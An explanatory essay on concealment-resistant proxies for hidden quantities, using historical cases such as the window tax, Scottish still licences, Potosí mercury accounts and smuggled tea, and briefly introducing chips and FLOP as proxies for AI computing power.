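# Observable proxies for hidden quantities, from smuggled trade to AI computing power

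## What makes an indicator hard to conceal

A proxy is an observable quantity measured in place of a hidden one. Usually the people who know the true figure benefit from hiding it. Tax offices, historians and arms inspectors all rely on proxies. More recently, so have governments that want to know who is building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

In the simplest case, a producer declares part of his output to a tax collector and secretly sells the rest. The collector cannot see those sales, but he can see the producer buy an input that the work requires. Spanish officials in colonial Peru, for example, could see the mercury that refiners used to extract silver from ore. If the collector knows roughly how much output each unit of input yields, he can estimate the total and compare it with the declaration.

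### The basic estimate and its two failures

The method is one line of arithmetic:

hidden quantity = conversion rate × observed proxy

A proxy is concealment-resistant when the party being measured would find it difficult or expensive to hide or falsify. The proxy's conversion rate is the amount of the hidden quantity that one unit of it represents.

People may hide or falsify a proxy. Britain taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 to 1851, and *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014) describes householders who camouflaged or boarded up windows until the collector had gone, and assessors who took bribes. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a modern case in which Volkswagen software detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test ended.

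An indicator can also fail when the count is correct but the rate used to convert it into the hidden quantity is wrong. Parliament taxed windows as a proxy for a house's value, and so for what its occupant could pay. Adam Smith objected that a country house renting for £10 a year might have more windows than a London house renting for £500. An assessor could count the windows in both houses correctly and still tax the poorer household more, because the value per window differs between houses. A conversion rate can also be wrong from the start, or be right at first and then drift.

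Suppose a refiner buys 100 units of mercury and the collector holds every receipt. If each unit of mercury yields between one and two units of silver, the refiner made between 100 and 200 units. Rechecking the receipts will not narrow this factor-of-two range, because the uncertainty comes from the conversion rate. Now suppose the refiner declared 90 units. The untaxed silver is then between 10 and 110 units, a factor of eleven, because subtracting the declared amount lowers both ends of the range without narrowing it.

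Differences between the producers being observed matter less when the observer only wants a total. If some refiners get one unit of silver from the same amount of mercury and others get two, a well-measured average will give a decent estimate for the whole province, but using it to tax each refiner would give almost all of them the wrong bill. If the average is wrong, including more refiners will not correct the estimate.

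### Five questions to ask of a proxy

The five questions below are working tests for comparing cases. They are not established in the literature as a set, and a proxy can do well on some and badly on others.

An indicator is harder to conceal when nobody can carry on the activity without it. Distilling whisky requires a still, so an excise officer who has found every still has found every distiller. Windows were a weaker indicator for taxing houses, because people could live without them. Schwab and Oates mention an apartment building in Edinburgh where the whole bedroom floor had no windows.

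An indicator is harder to conceal if it is visible from outside, physically large, or scarce. Before the window tax, England taxed hearths, and householders hated having the collectors, or "chimney-men", come into their houses to count them. Assessors could count windows from the street. Size made a similar difference among Scottish distilleries. According to Glen's *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914* (1969), the Lowland works at Kilbagie covered more than four acres, while a typical Highland still held about 30 gallons. Officers made 859 detections of illicit distilling in 1798, and Glen thinks that four or five times as many stills probably went on working. Scarcity helps when only a few sellers supply the thing, because an observer can watch them instead of the buyers.

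How hard an indicator is to conceal depends partly on who records it and what they gain by lying. Window-tax officials excused some houses "under various pretexts", and some wealthy people got exemptions. A record that a merchant kept for his own accounts is usually more reliable, because he didn't write it with a tax bill in mind. This no longer holds when buyer and seller both profit from the hidden trade, because they can agree on a false invoice.

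For Scottish stills, the conversion rate between capacity and output was hardly stable at all. From 1786 the government, which could not gauge the output of every still, charged Lowland distillers a yearly licence fee on each gallon of still capacity, assuming that a still could only run so often. The *excise, taxes, and distillation* entry in the Oxford Companion to Spirits & Cocktails puts the assumed rate at about four discharges a week. Middleton, who also wrote that entry, gives a maximum of seven in *Mothers of Scottish Invention* (2019). Distillers responded with shallow stills that boiled off very fast. Glen cites an allegation from Fife in the 1790s that some stillmen filled and ran a still 25 times in 24 hours, and the Oxford Companion entry has a 150-litre still discharging every three minutes by 1797, which would be 480 times a day. The two figures differ widely, but even the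 lower one is at least 25 times what the officials had assumed.

Malt use, itself a proxy, provides a cross-check on spirit output. Around 1800, four Fife distilleries had a combined still capacity of only 214 gallons, but a contemporary estimated from the malt they used that they made over 200,000 gallons of spirit a year, or more than 900 gallons per gallon of capacity. At four runs a week, they could have made at most 208 gallons per gallon of capacity, even if every run had filled the still with finished spirit, which no run does. The licence fee rose from £1.5 per gallon of capacity in 1786 to £162 by 1802. Some of that rise paid for war, but much of it was the government trying to keep up as distillers got more spirit from each gallon of capacity.

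An indicator is harder to conceal when the input it tracks is hard to replace. An input that an activity needs today may still be replaceable, because people look harder for substitutes once the input is taxed or inspected. Malt paid duty, so distillers replaced as much of it as they could with raw grain. According to a report from Aberdeen in the 1790s, all the barley would have been malted if there had been no duty on malt, and the spirit would have been much finer. Distillers were evidently willing to make worse whisky to reduce the duty they paid. A collector who estimated spirit production from malt alone would have missed a growing share of it.

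### Goodhart's law

Economists call what happened to the still licence Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked in a 1975 paper given in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (Goodhart 1975, in *Problems of monetary management*). In a later memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart 1997), he calls the remark a jocular footnote and words it slightly differently, with a government as the party that relies on the regularity.

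The case behind the joke began in 1970, when Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, found that the relation in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates looked quite stable. The Bank of England used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. Once free to compete, banks bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again. Broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred, grew far faster than incomes could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of its publication. The relation still held for a narrower measure of money. Goodhart noticed that in other countries too, the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen. Critics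 blamed loose monetary policy for the British failure, but Goodhart thought the change of regime had altered what the banks did.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original wording was weaker, claiming only that regularities *tend* to collapse. In a first-person note that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he concedes that he based the claim on limited observation, without deep analysis. He adds that authorities who have set a target want to be able to say they met it, so they may ignore the regulated party's manipulation of the figure.

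The window tax provides house-by-house evidence for the law. From 1747 a house with nine windows or fewer paid nothing on them, but a tenth window made all ten taxable at sixpence each, so adding it cost five shillings a year. Schwab and Oates collected records for 493 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, for 1747 to 1757. Of these houses, 18.9% had exactly nine windows, while 4.3% had eight and 4.3% had ten. There were similar peaks at 14 and 19 windows, just below the next two steps in the rate. In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows as well. In a sample of 170 houses from the following years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses are in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so differences between places may affect the comparison, but it is hard to think of another reason why seven windows should be so much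 more common than six (5.3%) or eight (2.9%) in the same two counties.

A peak like this alone does not show which of the two failures caused it. Householders may have bricked up their windows, or assessors may have recorded too few. Statisticians have read a similar surplus of French conscripts just under the army's minimum height as a sign of corruption. Schwab and Oates believe the window counts for the years after 1747, because the law had introduced heavy fines for evasion. If they are right, the count was accurate but its meaning had changed, because a house with nine windows might now belong to a family that would otherwise have had twelve. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat Goodhart's law as a family of several distinct failures.

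### Proxies for the past and proxies for control

All of this applies only when the people being measured can react. Historians who estimate silver output from mercury receipts are studying refiners who died centuries ago, so nothing they publish can change what those refiners bought. But when a regulator announces that it is counting mercury purchases, every refiner has a reason to buy mercury elsewhere or learn to use less. The rate for converting mercury to silver may be correct on the day of the announcement and wrong a year later, so the regulator has to keep measuring it.

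Historical records can be distorted too. Many exist only because an official was already using the proxy for control, so the people it measured had already reacted to it. Schwab and Oates preferred the returns from after 1747 because the earlier ones probably understate the number of windows. A historian using any old record has reason to find out whether the people in it knew that someone would use it to tax or punish them.

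Unlike historians, regulators can inspect and can fine people for lying. Under the 1747 Act, anyone who reopened a blocked window without telling the surveyor faced a fine of 20 shillings, 20 to 40 times the yearly tax on a window. But regulators' mistakes also affect living people. In an 1850 House of Commons debate, a speaker put the window tax at 29 to 30% of the rent for smaller houses, such as those in Baker Street, and at no more than 5% for many of the very large houses in Oxford Street.

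### Chips, training and FLOP

For AI, the candidate proxies are chips and the arithmetic they perform. An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best known are made by the American company Nvidia, whose H100 chip is often used as a unit for measuring computing power. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers. The chips run examples through the model, calculate how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months, with thousands of chips working together on the largest models. Inference is the use of the model after training, for instance to answer a question. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model produces a great many answers.

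A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, and some laws now attach duties to models above a set total. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. If 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who has counted the chips knows only their top speed. To calculate training compute, he also needs to know how many days they ran, at what share of full speed, and whether they were used for training rather than inference. Estimating what the finished model can do requires a further conversion, from training compute to capability.

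## Mercury purchases and untaxed silver in colonial Peru

Potosí, a mountain of silver ore in what is now Bolivia, lay in the Spanish viceroyalty of Peru. Its refiners owed the Crown a fifth of their silver, a tax called the *quinto*. Historians broadly accept that they paid it on only part of their output and that untaxed silver financed an illegal trade through Buenos Aires, but nobody recorded how much silver went untaxed. From the 1570s most of the refiners needed mercury, and the Crown controlled its sale. In *El consumo de azogue*, Noejovich (2002) compared the mercury they used with the silver they declared.

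### How mercury separates silver from ore

Before 1571, refiners at Potosí smelted ore in small furnaces called *huayras*, which were profitable only when the ore was rich, and output was falling. The viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, brought in two specialists from New Spain (colonial Mexico), where miners had refined silver with mercury since the 1550s. Within about ten years, registered output had grown roughly sixfold.

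*The Environmental History of Silver Refining in New Spain and Mexico* (Guerrero Quintero, 2015) describes the process, known as amalgamation. Workers milled the ore to a powder and wetted it into a mud. They mixed in salt, a copper compound and usually some lime and iron, which helped turn the silver sulphide in the ore into silver chloride. They then added five to ten times as much mercury, by weight, as the silver they expected to get, and people or animals trod the mixture for days or weeks. Some of the mercury reacted with the silver chloride to leave metallic silver, which dissolved in the rest of the mercury to form an amalgam. Washing carried off the mud, more than 99.6% of the solid matter. The refiners strained out the loose mercury through cloth and heated the amalgam under a hood. The mercury boiled off, leaving the silver, and condensed in water for reuse.

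Most of the mercury comes back in this way, but never all of it. Some reacts with chlorine to form calomel, a solid that washes away with the mud, and more escapes through spills, washing and leaky hoods. Refiners called the chemical loss *el consumido* and the physical loss *el perdido*. They had to replace both, so over several years a refiner's purchases followed the amount of silver he made. Historians can therefore use mercury accounts to estimate silver production.

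### The royal fifth and the mercury monopoly

Historians calculate Potosí's registered silver output from tax records. Refiners there paid the fifth and a 1.5% fee called the Cobos, together 21.2% of their silver. Peru's central bank (BCRP) reprints the historian Peter Bakewell's figures in *Total anual del quinto y derecho de Cobos*. The Potosí treasury received 810,268 pesos in 1600, which at that tax rate implies a registered output of 722,650 marks of silver. A mark was half a Spanish pound and a quintal was 100 pounds (about 46 kg), so this was about 3,600 quintals. The series omits untaxed silver, which never passed through the treasury. Tax accounts for Zacatecas, a mining town in New Spain, have the same gap, and they are the only continuous source on output there, according to *The Production of Silver* (2010).

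The mercury trade left records separate from the silver tax returns. Toledo made the mercury mines at Huancavelica, in the Peruvian highlands, a state monopoly, and the Crown distributed their output through the royal treasuries, a system that Gavira and Povea trace as far as the mining town of Oruro. Bakewell writes that when the Crown tried to set up a similar monopoly in New Spain between 1559 and 1572, it wanted to profit from selling mercury and to keep the miners supplied. Catching tax evaders was therefore probably not its main purpose in Peru. But selling mercury on this scale required accounts, so officials recorded what Huancavelica delivered and what arrived by sea from Europe, and historians can compare those accounts with the tax returns. Officials could also watch one mine and a few ports instead of every refinery.

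### Noejovich's mercury balance

Nobody recorded directly how much mercury Peru's refiners used up, so Noejovich calculated it for four periods:

mercury used = production + imports − exports + opening stock − closing stock

He took production from a register of the mercury that Huancavelica delivered to the treasury, and stocks from inventories at the end of viceroys' terms. Some inventories are vague. The 1648 inventory gives between 25,000 and 36,000 quintals, and he had no figure for 1700, so he assumed 25,000. He then divided the mercury by the silver registered at Potosí.

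| Period | Mercury used (thousand quintals) | Registered silver (thousand quintals) | Mercury per unit of silver, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1571–1604 | 138.6–141.6 | 117.0 | 1.2 |
| 1605–1639 | 226–229 | 119.0 | 1.9 |
| 1640–1648 | 56.8–67.8 | 24.7 | 2.3–2.75 |
| 1649–1700 | 249.9–260.9 | 100.5 | 2.5–2.6 |

Between the first period and the last, registered silver fell from about 3,400 quintals a year to 1,900, while mercury use rose from about 4,100 quintals a year to at least 4,800. Peru also imported more mercury from Europe during the decades when registered silver fell. Noejovich concludes that refiners used much of the extra mercury to make silver they did not register.

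He reports a total of 709,600 quintals of mercury for the 130 years, almost exactly twice the registered silver. His figures for the four periods add up to 685,300, or 1.9 times the silver. The error makes little difference to his argument, which depends on the change from one period to the next.

### How far the estimate depends on the ratio

To estimate untaxed silver from surplus mercury, Noejovich needed to know how much mercury it took to produce a unit of silver. Estimates vary widely. Mervyn Lang, a historian of the mercury monopoly, put total use at 12 to 14 ounces of mercury per eight-ounce mark of silver, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.75 by weight. A colonial official who reviewed the years 1571 to 1696 assumed equal weights of mercury and silver plus wastage of 25%, which gives a ratio of 1.33. Noejovich used 1.75 for 1605–39 and 2 for later years, a rate he thought generous to the miners.

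For 1649–1700, with 250,000 quintals of mercury and 100,500 of registered silver, the choice of ratio has these effects:

| Mercury needed per unit of silver | Total silver made (quintals) | Unregistered silver (quintals) | Unregistered share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 188,000 | 87,000 | 47% |
| 1.75 | 143,000 | 42,000 | 30% |
| 2.0 | 125,000 | 24,500 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | almost none | almost 0% |

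All these ratios appear in the colonial records or in the work of historians who have used those records. Depending on the ratio, the estimate of fraud ranges from none to almost half of Potosí's silver. Even ratios of 1.33 and 2 give estimates of unregistered silver that differ by a factor of about three and a half.

The vague inventories add some uncertainty. At a 2:1 ratio, the unregistered silver for 1640–48 comes to 9,200 quintals if the mercury stock in 1648 was 25,000 quintals, and 3,700 if it was 36,000. This error cancels out over a longer span, because mercury left out of one period's count is included in the next. With Noejovich's own ratios, the unregistered silver for 1605–1700 totals about 45,000 quintals with either stock figure, equal to nearly a fifth of the registered silver.

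The method fails for the earliest period, 1571–1604. At a mercury-to-silver ratio of 2:1, the mercury used in those years would have produced about 70,000 quintals of silver, but refiners registered 117,000. Even at 1.33:1, it would have produced only about 106,000. Either refiners needed less mercury in those years or much of the silver was smelted in furnaces, without mercury.

### What refiners needed and what officials issued

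Much of the older literature gives the ratio as one pound of mercury per mark of silver, which is two to one by weight because a mark is half a pound. Noejovich calls this an institutional ratio, the rate at which officials issued mercury to refiners in proportion to the silver they had registered, and argues that it was never a technical requirement. *Producción de plata y consumo de azogue* (Noejovich 2001), which compares Peru with New Spain, describes it as a negotiable ceiling on what officials would tolerate. The technical ratio was the amount of mercury that refining actually consumed per unit of silver, which Lang had put at 1.5 to 1.75.

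A refiner who needed less mercury than his ration could make extra silver and sell it untaxed without breaking the mercury rule. Suppose he registers one mark of silver and receives two marks' weight of mercury. If he needs only 1.5 marks of mercury to make a mark of silver, he can make 1.33 marks, register one and sell the remaining third of a mark untaxed. The mark he registered entitles him to the same ration again. The unregistered share of his output is one minus the technical ratio divided by the institutional one, here 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. A refiner who needed only 1.33 marks of mercury could hide a third of his silver.

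Refiners had to register some silver to get mercury, but the rule also let them work out how much they could safely leave unregistered. The rule does not fully explain Noejovich's balance, in which the ratio of mercury to registered silver is well above two after 1640. The ratio could not have settled there if officials had kept to 2:1. Noejovich infers that officials and refiners also bargained over the rule. In his view, part of the fraud, which he calls the "margin of fraud", was public knowledge, and the authorities tolerated it as long as nobody took too much.

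Potosí's officials were capable of corruption. Gómez de la Rocha, an alcalde (municipal magistrate) of the city, led a scheme to put less silver in the coinage and was executed in 1654. In 1659 the viceroy sent an official to stop abuses of the forced-labour draft, and the official was murdered the next year. The mercury monopoly's accounts are therefore good evidence of how much mercury officials issued, but not of whether they enforced the rule.

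### Poorer ore and higher losses

Potosí's ore may have got worse. As miners used up the rich veins, each pound of silver came with more mud, and more mercury could be lost in washing. Noejovich accepted that poorer ore increases the physical loss of mercury, though not the chemical loss. But he assumed that the chemical reaction consumed mercury equal to the weight of the silver, so a mercury-to-silver ratio of 2.5 meant that refiners were losing a further 150% of the silver's weight in mercury. He thought losses that large were technically impossible, particularly as refiners had every reason to save mercury and should have improved with practice. He was also suspicious because the ratio rose fastest between 1621 and 1644 and then more slowly, a pattern for which he saw no technical reason.

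The timing is weak evidence, because miners can run into a bad stretch of ore, and other frauds in the same decades do not prove this one. His argument from the size of the losses depends on the chemistry, which Guerrero Quintero has since worked out. In the main reaction, mercury replaces silver in silver chloride:

2AgCl + 2Hg → 2Ag + Hg₂Cl₂

Each atom of silver costs one atom of mercury, and a mercury atom weighs 1.86 times as much as a silver atom. The chemical loss can therefore be 1.86 by weight, not the 1:1 that refiners believed in and Noejovich took over from Lang. Silver already present in the ore as metal needs no such reaction, and added iron or copper can do part of the mercury's work. To include the physical losses, Guerrero Quintero assumes that refiners put in seven parts of mercury for each part of silver:

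mercury lost ÷ silver made = 1.86*a* + (7 − 1.86*a*)*b*

Here *a* is the share of the ore's silver that is chemically bound as chloride or sulphide, and *b* is the fraction of the mercury left after the reaction that the refiner physically loses. If all the silver is bound, a ratio of 2.5 requires *b* to be about 12.5%. The same ratio looked to Noejovich like an absurd loss of 150%. Guerrero Quintero thinks physical losses were usually below 15%, so 2.5 is high but possible without fraud.

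Records from working refineries give Noejovich more support. Guerrero Quintero collected ratios from Peru, New Spain and Honduras over three centuries, and they average 1.8, give or take 0.3. The highest ratios, 2.6, come from New Spain. For Potosí he lists 1.4 in 1588, 1.3 in 1635, 1.7 from a biography of a seventeenth-century silver magnate, and 1.5 in the 1750s. If refiners there still managed 1.5 in the 1750s, it is hard to see why they would have needed 2.5 two or three generations earlier.

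Poorer ore could have raised the ratio, at least until refiners learned to use less mercury on it. The ratio in the equation does not depend on how much silver a quintal of ore contains, but Guerrero Quintero also reports that refiners hardly ever tested their ore and instead measured out ingredients by the weight of the mud. A refiner whose ore held half the silver he expected would have used fourteen parts of mercury per part of silver instead of seven. With the same 5% physical loss, his ratio would rise from 2.1 to about 2.5.

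The kind of ore may have mattered more than its richness. With no physical losses, ore in which 65% of the silver is bound needs 1.2 parts of mercury, and ore in which all of it is bound needs 1.86. Such a change would account for most of the increase between Noejovich's first two periods even if every refiner was honest. Noejovich acknowledges that historians don't know precisely what type of ore the miners were digging.

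One way around the problem is to estimate how much silver the refineries could produce, which requires neither set of accounts. *Chemistry as a tool for historical research*, an earlier paper by Guerrero (2012), tried this after testing the mercury ratio as a way to estimate contraband silver from Potosí and Oruro between 1576 and 1650.

### One mountain's silver and a whole viceroyalty's mercury

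Noejovich divided the mercury available to the whole viceroyalty by the silver registered at Potosí alone, which is a larger problem for the balance than ore. He justified this by Potosí's 88% share of the viceroyalty's metal taxes, but conceded that a finer estimate should include the other mines. If those mines registered the remaining 12% of the silver, total registered silver for 1649–1700 was about 114,000 quintals, and the ratio of mercury to silver falls from 2.5 to 2.2. At the 2:1 benchmark, unregistered silver then falls from 24,500 quintals to about 11,000.

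Bakewell had already made a more direct comparison in 1975, using only the mercury that officials recorded as entering Potosí. His results, which the central bank reprints in BCRP's *Producción de plata aproximada según el mercurio introducido en Potosí*, look very different. Each decade of mercury is paired with a decade of silver that starts one year later, to allow for refining time. For mercury that arrived in 1593–1602, refiners registered 166 marks of silver per quintal, or 1.2 parts mercury to one part silver by weight. The lowest yield was 118 marks per quintal, a ratio of 1.7, in the decade beginning in 1646. By 1676–85 the ratio had fallen back to 1.5.

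Bakewell's figure for silver registered at Potosí, about 2,000 quintals a year for the four decades from 1647, is close to Noejovich's 1,900 for 1649–1700. But Bakewell estimates that only about 3,200 quintals of mercury reached the city each year, while Noejovich counts 4,800 or more. The missing third may have gone to Oruro and other mines, been kept in stores that no inventory covered, or entered Potosí without passing the officials.

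The estimate of untaxed silver depends heavily on which of these happened. Bakewell's mercury figures and the 2:1 benchmark imply that there was none in any decade. With a ratio of 1.33, his figures imply that refiners hid about 15,000 quintals over the last four decades of his table, while Noejovich's figures give 87,000 at the same ratio for a period only twelve years longer. The mercury records are compatible with large-scale evasion at Potosí, but they do not establish how large it was. Noejovich's ratio probably rises partly because he counted mercury that went elsewhere.

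### Silver without mercury, and mercury without records

Silver that refiners smelted does not appear in mercury accounts. José de Acosta, a Jesuit who wrote about Peru in 1590, reported that the number of furnaces at Potosí had fallen from more than 6,000 to 1,000 or 2,000 at most, and a 1581 letter to the viceroy claimed that refiners had abandoned them altogether. Noejovich left smelting out of his projection because he considered it minor in the seventeenth century. Smelted silver that was registered makes the mercury ratio look lower and conceals some of the fraud, while smelted silver that was not registered appears in neither set of accounts. He therefore thought the true gap was larger than his estimate.

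Smelting was far more important in New Spain than in Peru. At Zacatecas between 1672 and 1698, only about half the registered silver came from amalgamation, and the share varied a good deal from year to year. When more mercury arrived there, registered smelted silver fell. Refiners may have switched to amalgamation because it was more profitable. Noejovich suggests that they may instead have registered their amalgamated silver because it earned them more mercury, and hidden their smelted silver. If so, an official who used mercury to estimate output would have been tracking the silver that refiners had most reason to declare.

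Unrecorded movements of mercury can bias the estimate of silver output in either direction. Refiners made more silver than the accounts imply if mercury went from Huancavelica to Potosí off the books, and less if smugglers took mercury out of Peru after the treasury had counted it. Traders were already moving mercury between Peru and New Spain before the monopoly was secure. Vázquez Mendoza's *Usurpation of the Royal Treasury to defraud the tax authorities* follows three ships that Lima merchants used to carry Peruvian mercury to New Spain between 1567 and 1571, while the trade was still unrestricted.

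### Expected yields in New Spain

Officials in New Spain used the mercury ratio to check individual refiners. They expressed it as the marks of silver expected from each quintal of mercury, called the *correspondido* or *correspondencia*. Refiners at Parral, in the north, had to record the mercury they used in books that officials inspected. The usual standard of a pound of mercury per mark of silver equals 100 marks per quintal. The same rate appears in a 1692 lawsuit over the Count of Santa Rosa's mercury debt to the treasury at Zacatecas, where 165 quintals of mercury correspond to 16,500 marks of silver. Such a round figure looks more like the product of an official rate than the measured output of a refinery.

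A single rate suited few mines. Under a rate of 100 marks of silver per quintal of mercury, a refiner at Guanajuato, where the yield was about 125, could register 100 and keep a fifth of his silver untaxed. An honest refiner at Bolaños, where the usual yield was 85, would have come up 15 marks short on every quintal. To detect fraud without accusing honest refiners, officials needed a separate rate for each district and had to revise it when the ore changed. Guerrero Quintero regards the correspondencia as a sound tool for historians because chemistry determines most of its value, but the figures he collected for New Spain range from 80 to 140 marks per quintal.

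Even an accurate estimate of the silver produced per unit of mercury would not have revealed one common fraud. In New Spain, producers paid a tax of a tenth on their own silver, while dealers paid a fifth on silver they had bought. A dealer could therefore halve his tax by registering his silver as a producer's. Because all of this silver was registered, the total still matched the amount expected from the mercury used.

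## Smuggled tea, unregistered treasure and missing imports

Mercury accounts let historians work from an input to the silver it produced. Trade across a border offers a more direct check, because two parties usually record the same cargo. A smuggler has to deceive the customs officer at the port of arrival. He often has no reason to deceive the clerk at the port of departure, and he can't easily deceive the merchant who is waiting for payment. Mirror statistics are two parties' separate records of the same trade, compared to find what one of them left out:

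missing goods = goods the sender recorded − goods the receiver recorded

A pound of tea weighs the same in Canton as in London, so the conversion rate should be one. But two honestly kept records of the same trade also disagree, sometimes by more than smuggling would explain.

### American silver in the Dutch newspapers

Spain required all gold and silver from its American colonies to pass through the House of Trade in Seville, where officials registered it. Earl Hamilton, an American economic historian, used the registers to build a series of registered imports from 1503 to 1660, when compulsory registration ended. He knew about smuggling, and in Hamilton (1929) he described the Crown's measures against it in America, on the treasure fleets and in Spanish waters. *Hamilton and the Price Revolution*, Munro's review of Hamilton's 1934 book, compares Hamilton's silver figures with data on mine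 output that Hamilton did not have.

| Years | Silver registered at Seville (kg a year) | Recorded output of the main mines (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1546–50 | 18,700 | 64,800 |
| 1591–95 | 273,000 | 219,500 |
| 1626–30 | 206,000 | 178,500 |
| 1656–60 | 28,000 | 130,100 |
| 1661–65 | no register | 101,500 |
| 1686–90 | no register | 143,200 |

The mines are Potosí and Zacatecas, joined in the 1680s by Sombrerete in Mexico. From 1551 to 1660 Seville registered 16.9 million kg of silver, and the first two mines produced 17.1 million. This close match, which Munro takes as a sign that Hamilton's data are accurate, is partly a coincidence, because an early excess in the register offset a later shortfall. The register covered silver from every mine, so in the 1590s it exceeded the output of these two. By 1656–60 it had fallen to about a fifth of their output.

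Some of the silver that never reached Seville was not smuggled. Peru's treasury kept 41% of its public revenue in the colony in the 1590s and 99% in the 1680s, when it was paying for forts and garrisons. Mexico also shipped silver across the Pacific to the Philippines, but recorded shipments peaked at about 9,400 kg a year in the 1630s, less than a tenth of the gap between mine output and registered imports in 1656–60.

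Michel Morineau, a French economic historian, used Dutch gazettes, newspapers that reported the treasure arriving from America. In his series, the silver trade revived strongly after the 1660s, and *Was There a 17th Century Crisis in Spanish America?* (Klein and Serrano Hernández, 2018) places its all-time peak in the 1690s. Munro calculates that the arrivals in Morineau's 1985 book, with gold converted to its value in silver, were between 3.7 and 18.7 times the recorded mine output for 1660–1700. Even the lowest multiple implies about 370,000 kg a year, over a third more than Seville's registered peak.

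Newspapers could plausibly have known more than the Treasury, because owners of private silver had good reason not to register it. In 1655 the king put 67% of the money registered on one group of ships at the Treasury's disposal, after his council had found only 26.6% for him. HistoryLab's *Type of funds recorded as particulares on the quicksilver ships* traces the difference to funds registered in the names of private individuals. Klein and Serrano Hernández write that taxes and confiscations of this kind drove private silver out of the official fleets.

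Merchants in Amsterdam could not confiscate anyone's silver, and they needed to know how much had arrived because much of it was payment for northern European goods. Spanish goods made up only 6% of the value of the cargo that Spain sent to America in the 1686 fleet. Since the sixteenth century, bankers had also been expanding credit when they expected a treasure fleet, so a false report could cost them money. Foreign consuls in Spain followed the same trade, and in the later seventeenth century they estimated that the goods on the outgoing fleets were worth at least ten times their official value.

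Munro is unconvinced by the gazettes. He objects that many of their reports were speculation, that Morineau's publications of 1968 and 1985 give very different figures, and that neither publication clearly separates gold from silver. He also thinks the reported amounts are far too large for the mines to have produced.

His comparison with the mines has problems too. A multiple of 18.7 would mean at least 1.9 million kg a year, while Klein and Serrano Hernández cite an estimate for all of Spanish America that averages about 500,000 kg a year over three centuries. Someone may have mistaken a five-year total for a yearly average. A fifth of 18.7 is 3.7, the same as his lowest multiple, and Munro could not tell whether one of Morineau's graphs showed five-year totals or yearly averages. His mine figures also leave out untaxed silver and the mines of Guanajuato and Pachuca, where output was growing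 rapidly.

The other evidence is mixed. Prices fell by about a quarter in England between the late 1640s and the late 1680s and by more than a third in Brabant, which Munro takes as a sign that silver coin was scarce. Total mine output rose in the 1670s and 1680s, as the revival Morineau describes would require, but fell in the 1690s, when his figures for arrivals peak. However, Spain's exports of fine textiles, metal goods and paper to America grew in the later seventeenth century, while registered silver imports dropped below 2% of their 1650 level. The colonists must have paid for those goods somehow, so the collapse Hamilton found looks mostly like a fall in registration and royal remittances. It is still unclear whether arrivals passed the peak of the 1590s.

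### Tea bought at Canton

In 1767 a pound of bohea, a black tea, sold at auction in London for 2s 1d before tax and 4s 5d after it, a tax of 112%. The same tea cost 1s 10d in Amsterdam. A smuggler who bought it there could match the legal price and still have 2s 7d a pound for boats, losses and profit. Smugglers' customers were often respectable. The Boston Tea Party Ships & Museum quotes the diary of James Woodforde, an English clergyman who paid "Andrews the smuggler" for a bag of tea in March 1777 and gave him some gin.

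British customs officers could not count this tea, but it had all come from China, and European companies had bought it at the port of Canton. The Dutch and Danish companies kept accounts of what they bought. They were breaking no law at home by selling to someone who meant to land the tea in Sussex, and Denmark charged only 1% on tea for re-export, so there was little to gain by hiding it. A historian can start from the purchases at Canton and subtract the tea that went elsewhere:

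tea smuggled into Britain = continental companies' purchases − tea drunk on the Continent − tea shipped to other markets − additions to stocks

Hoh-cheung and Lorna Mui worked from the continental companies' purchases. They examined the trade in *Smuggling and the British Tea Trade before 1784* (Mui and Mui 1968). In *'Trends in Eighteenth-Century Smuggling' Reconsidered* (Mui and Mui 1975), a reply to fellow economic historian W. A. Cole about his estimates, they argued that levels of tea smuggling were low.

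Their starting figure is hard to falsify, but subtraction widens the uncertainty, as it did with undeclared silver. Estimating how much smuggled tea the British drank requires knowing how much tea the Dutch and Germans drank legally. Suppose, using invented figures, that the companies bought exactly 12 million pounds of tea and people outside Britain drank between 8 and 10 million. Smugglers would then have brought in between 2 and 4 million.

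The Commutation Act of 1784 provides a separate check. Parliament cut the tea duty to a small fraction of its former level and raised the window tax to replace the revenue. In a pamphlet that year on the "Tea & Window Act", the tea merchant Richard Twining called the smuggler a formidable rival. If the high duty had kept smugglers in business, the cut should have moved their customers to legal tea, and the East India Company's legal sales did rise steeply.

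The increase in legal sales may include more than tea that had previously been smuggled, because cheaper tea also attracts new drinkers, and shopkeepers may stock up when the price falls. If smuggling stopped completely after the Act, the increase is an upper limit on what smugglers had been selling, but if some smuggling continued, they could have been selling more than that. Buyers of smuggled tea were already paying less than the legal price, so they had less reason to drink more after the cut than people who had always bought legally.

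A smaller cut in duty in 1767 had much less effect. Consumption of legal tea grew for a year, but sales then rose little until 1772, and unsold tea piled up in the Company's warehouses. Smugglers could probably still undercut the legal price.

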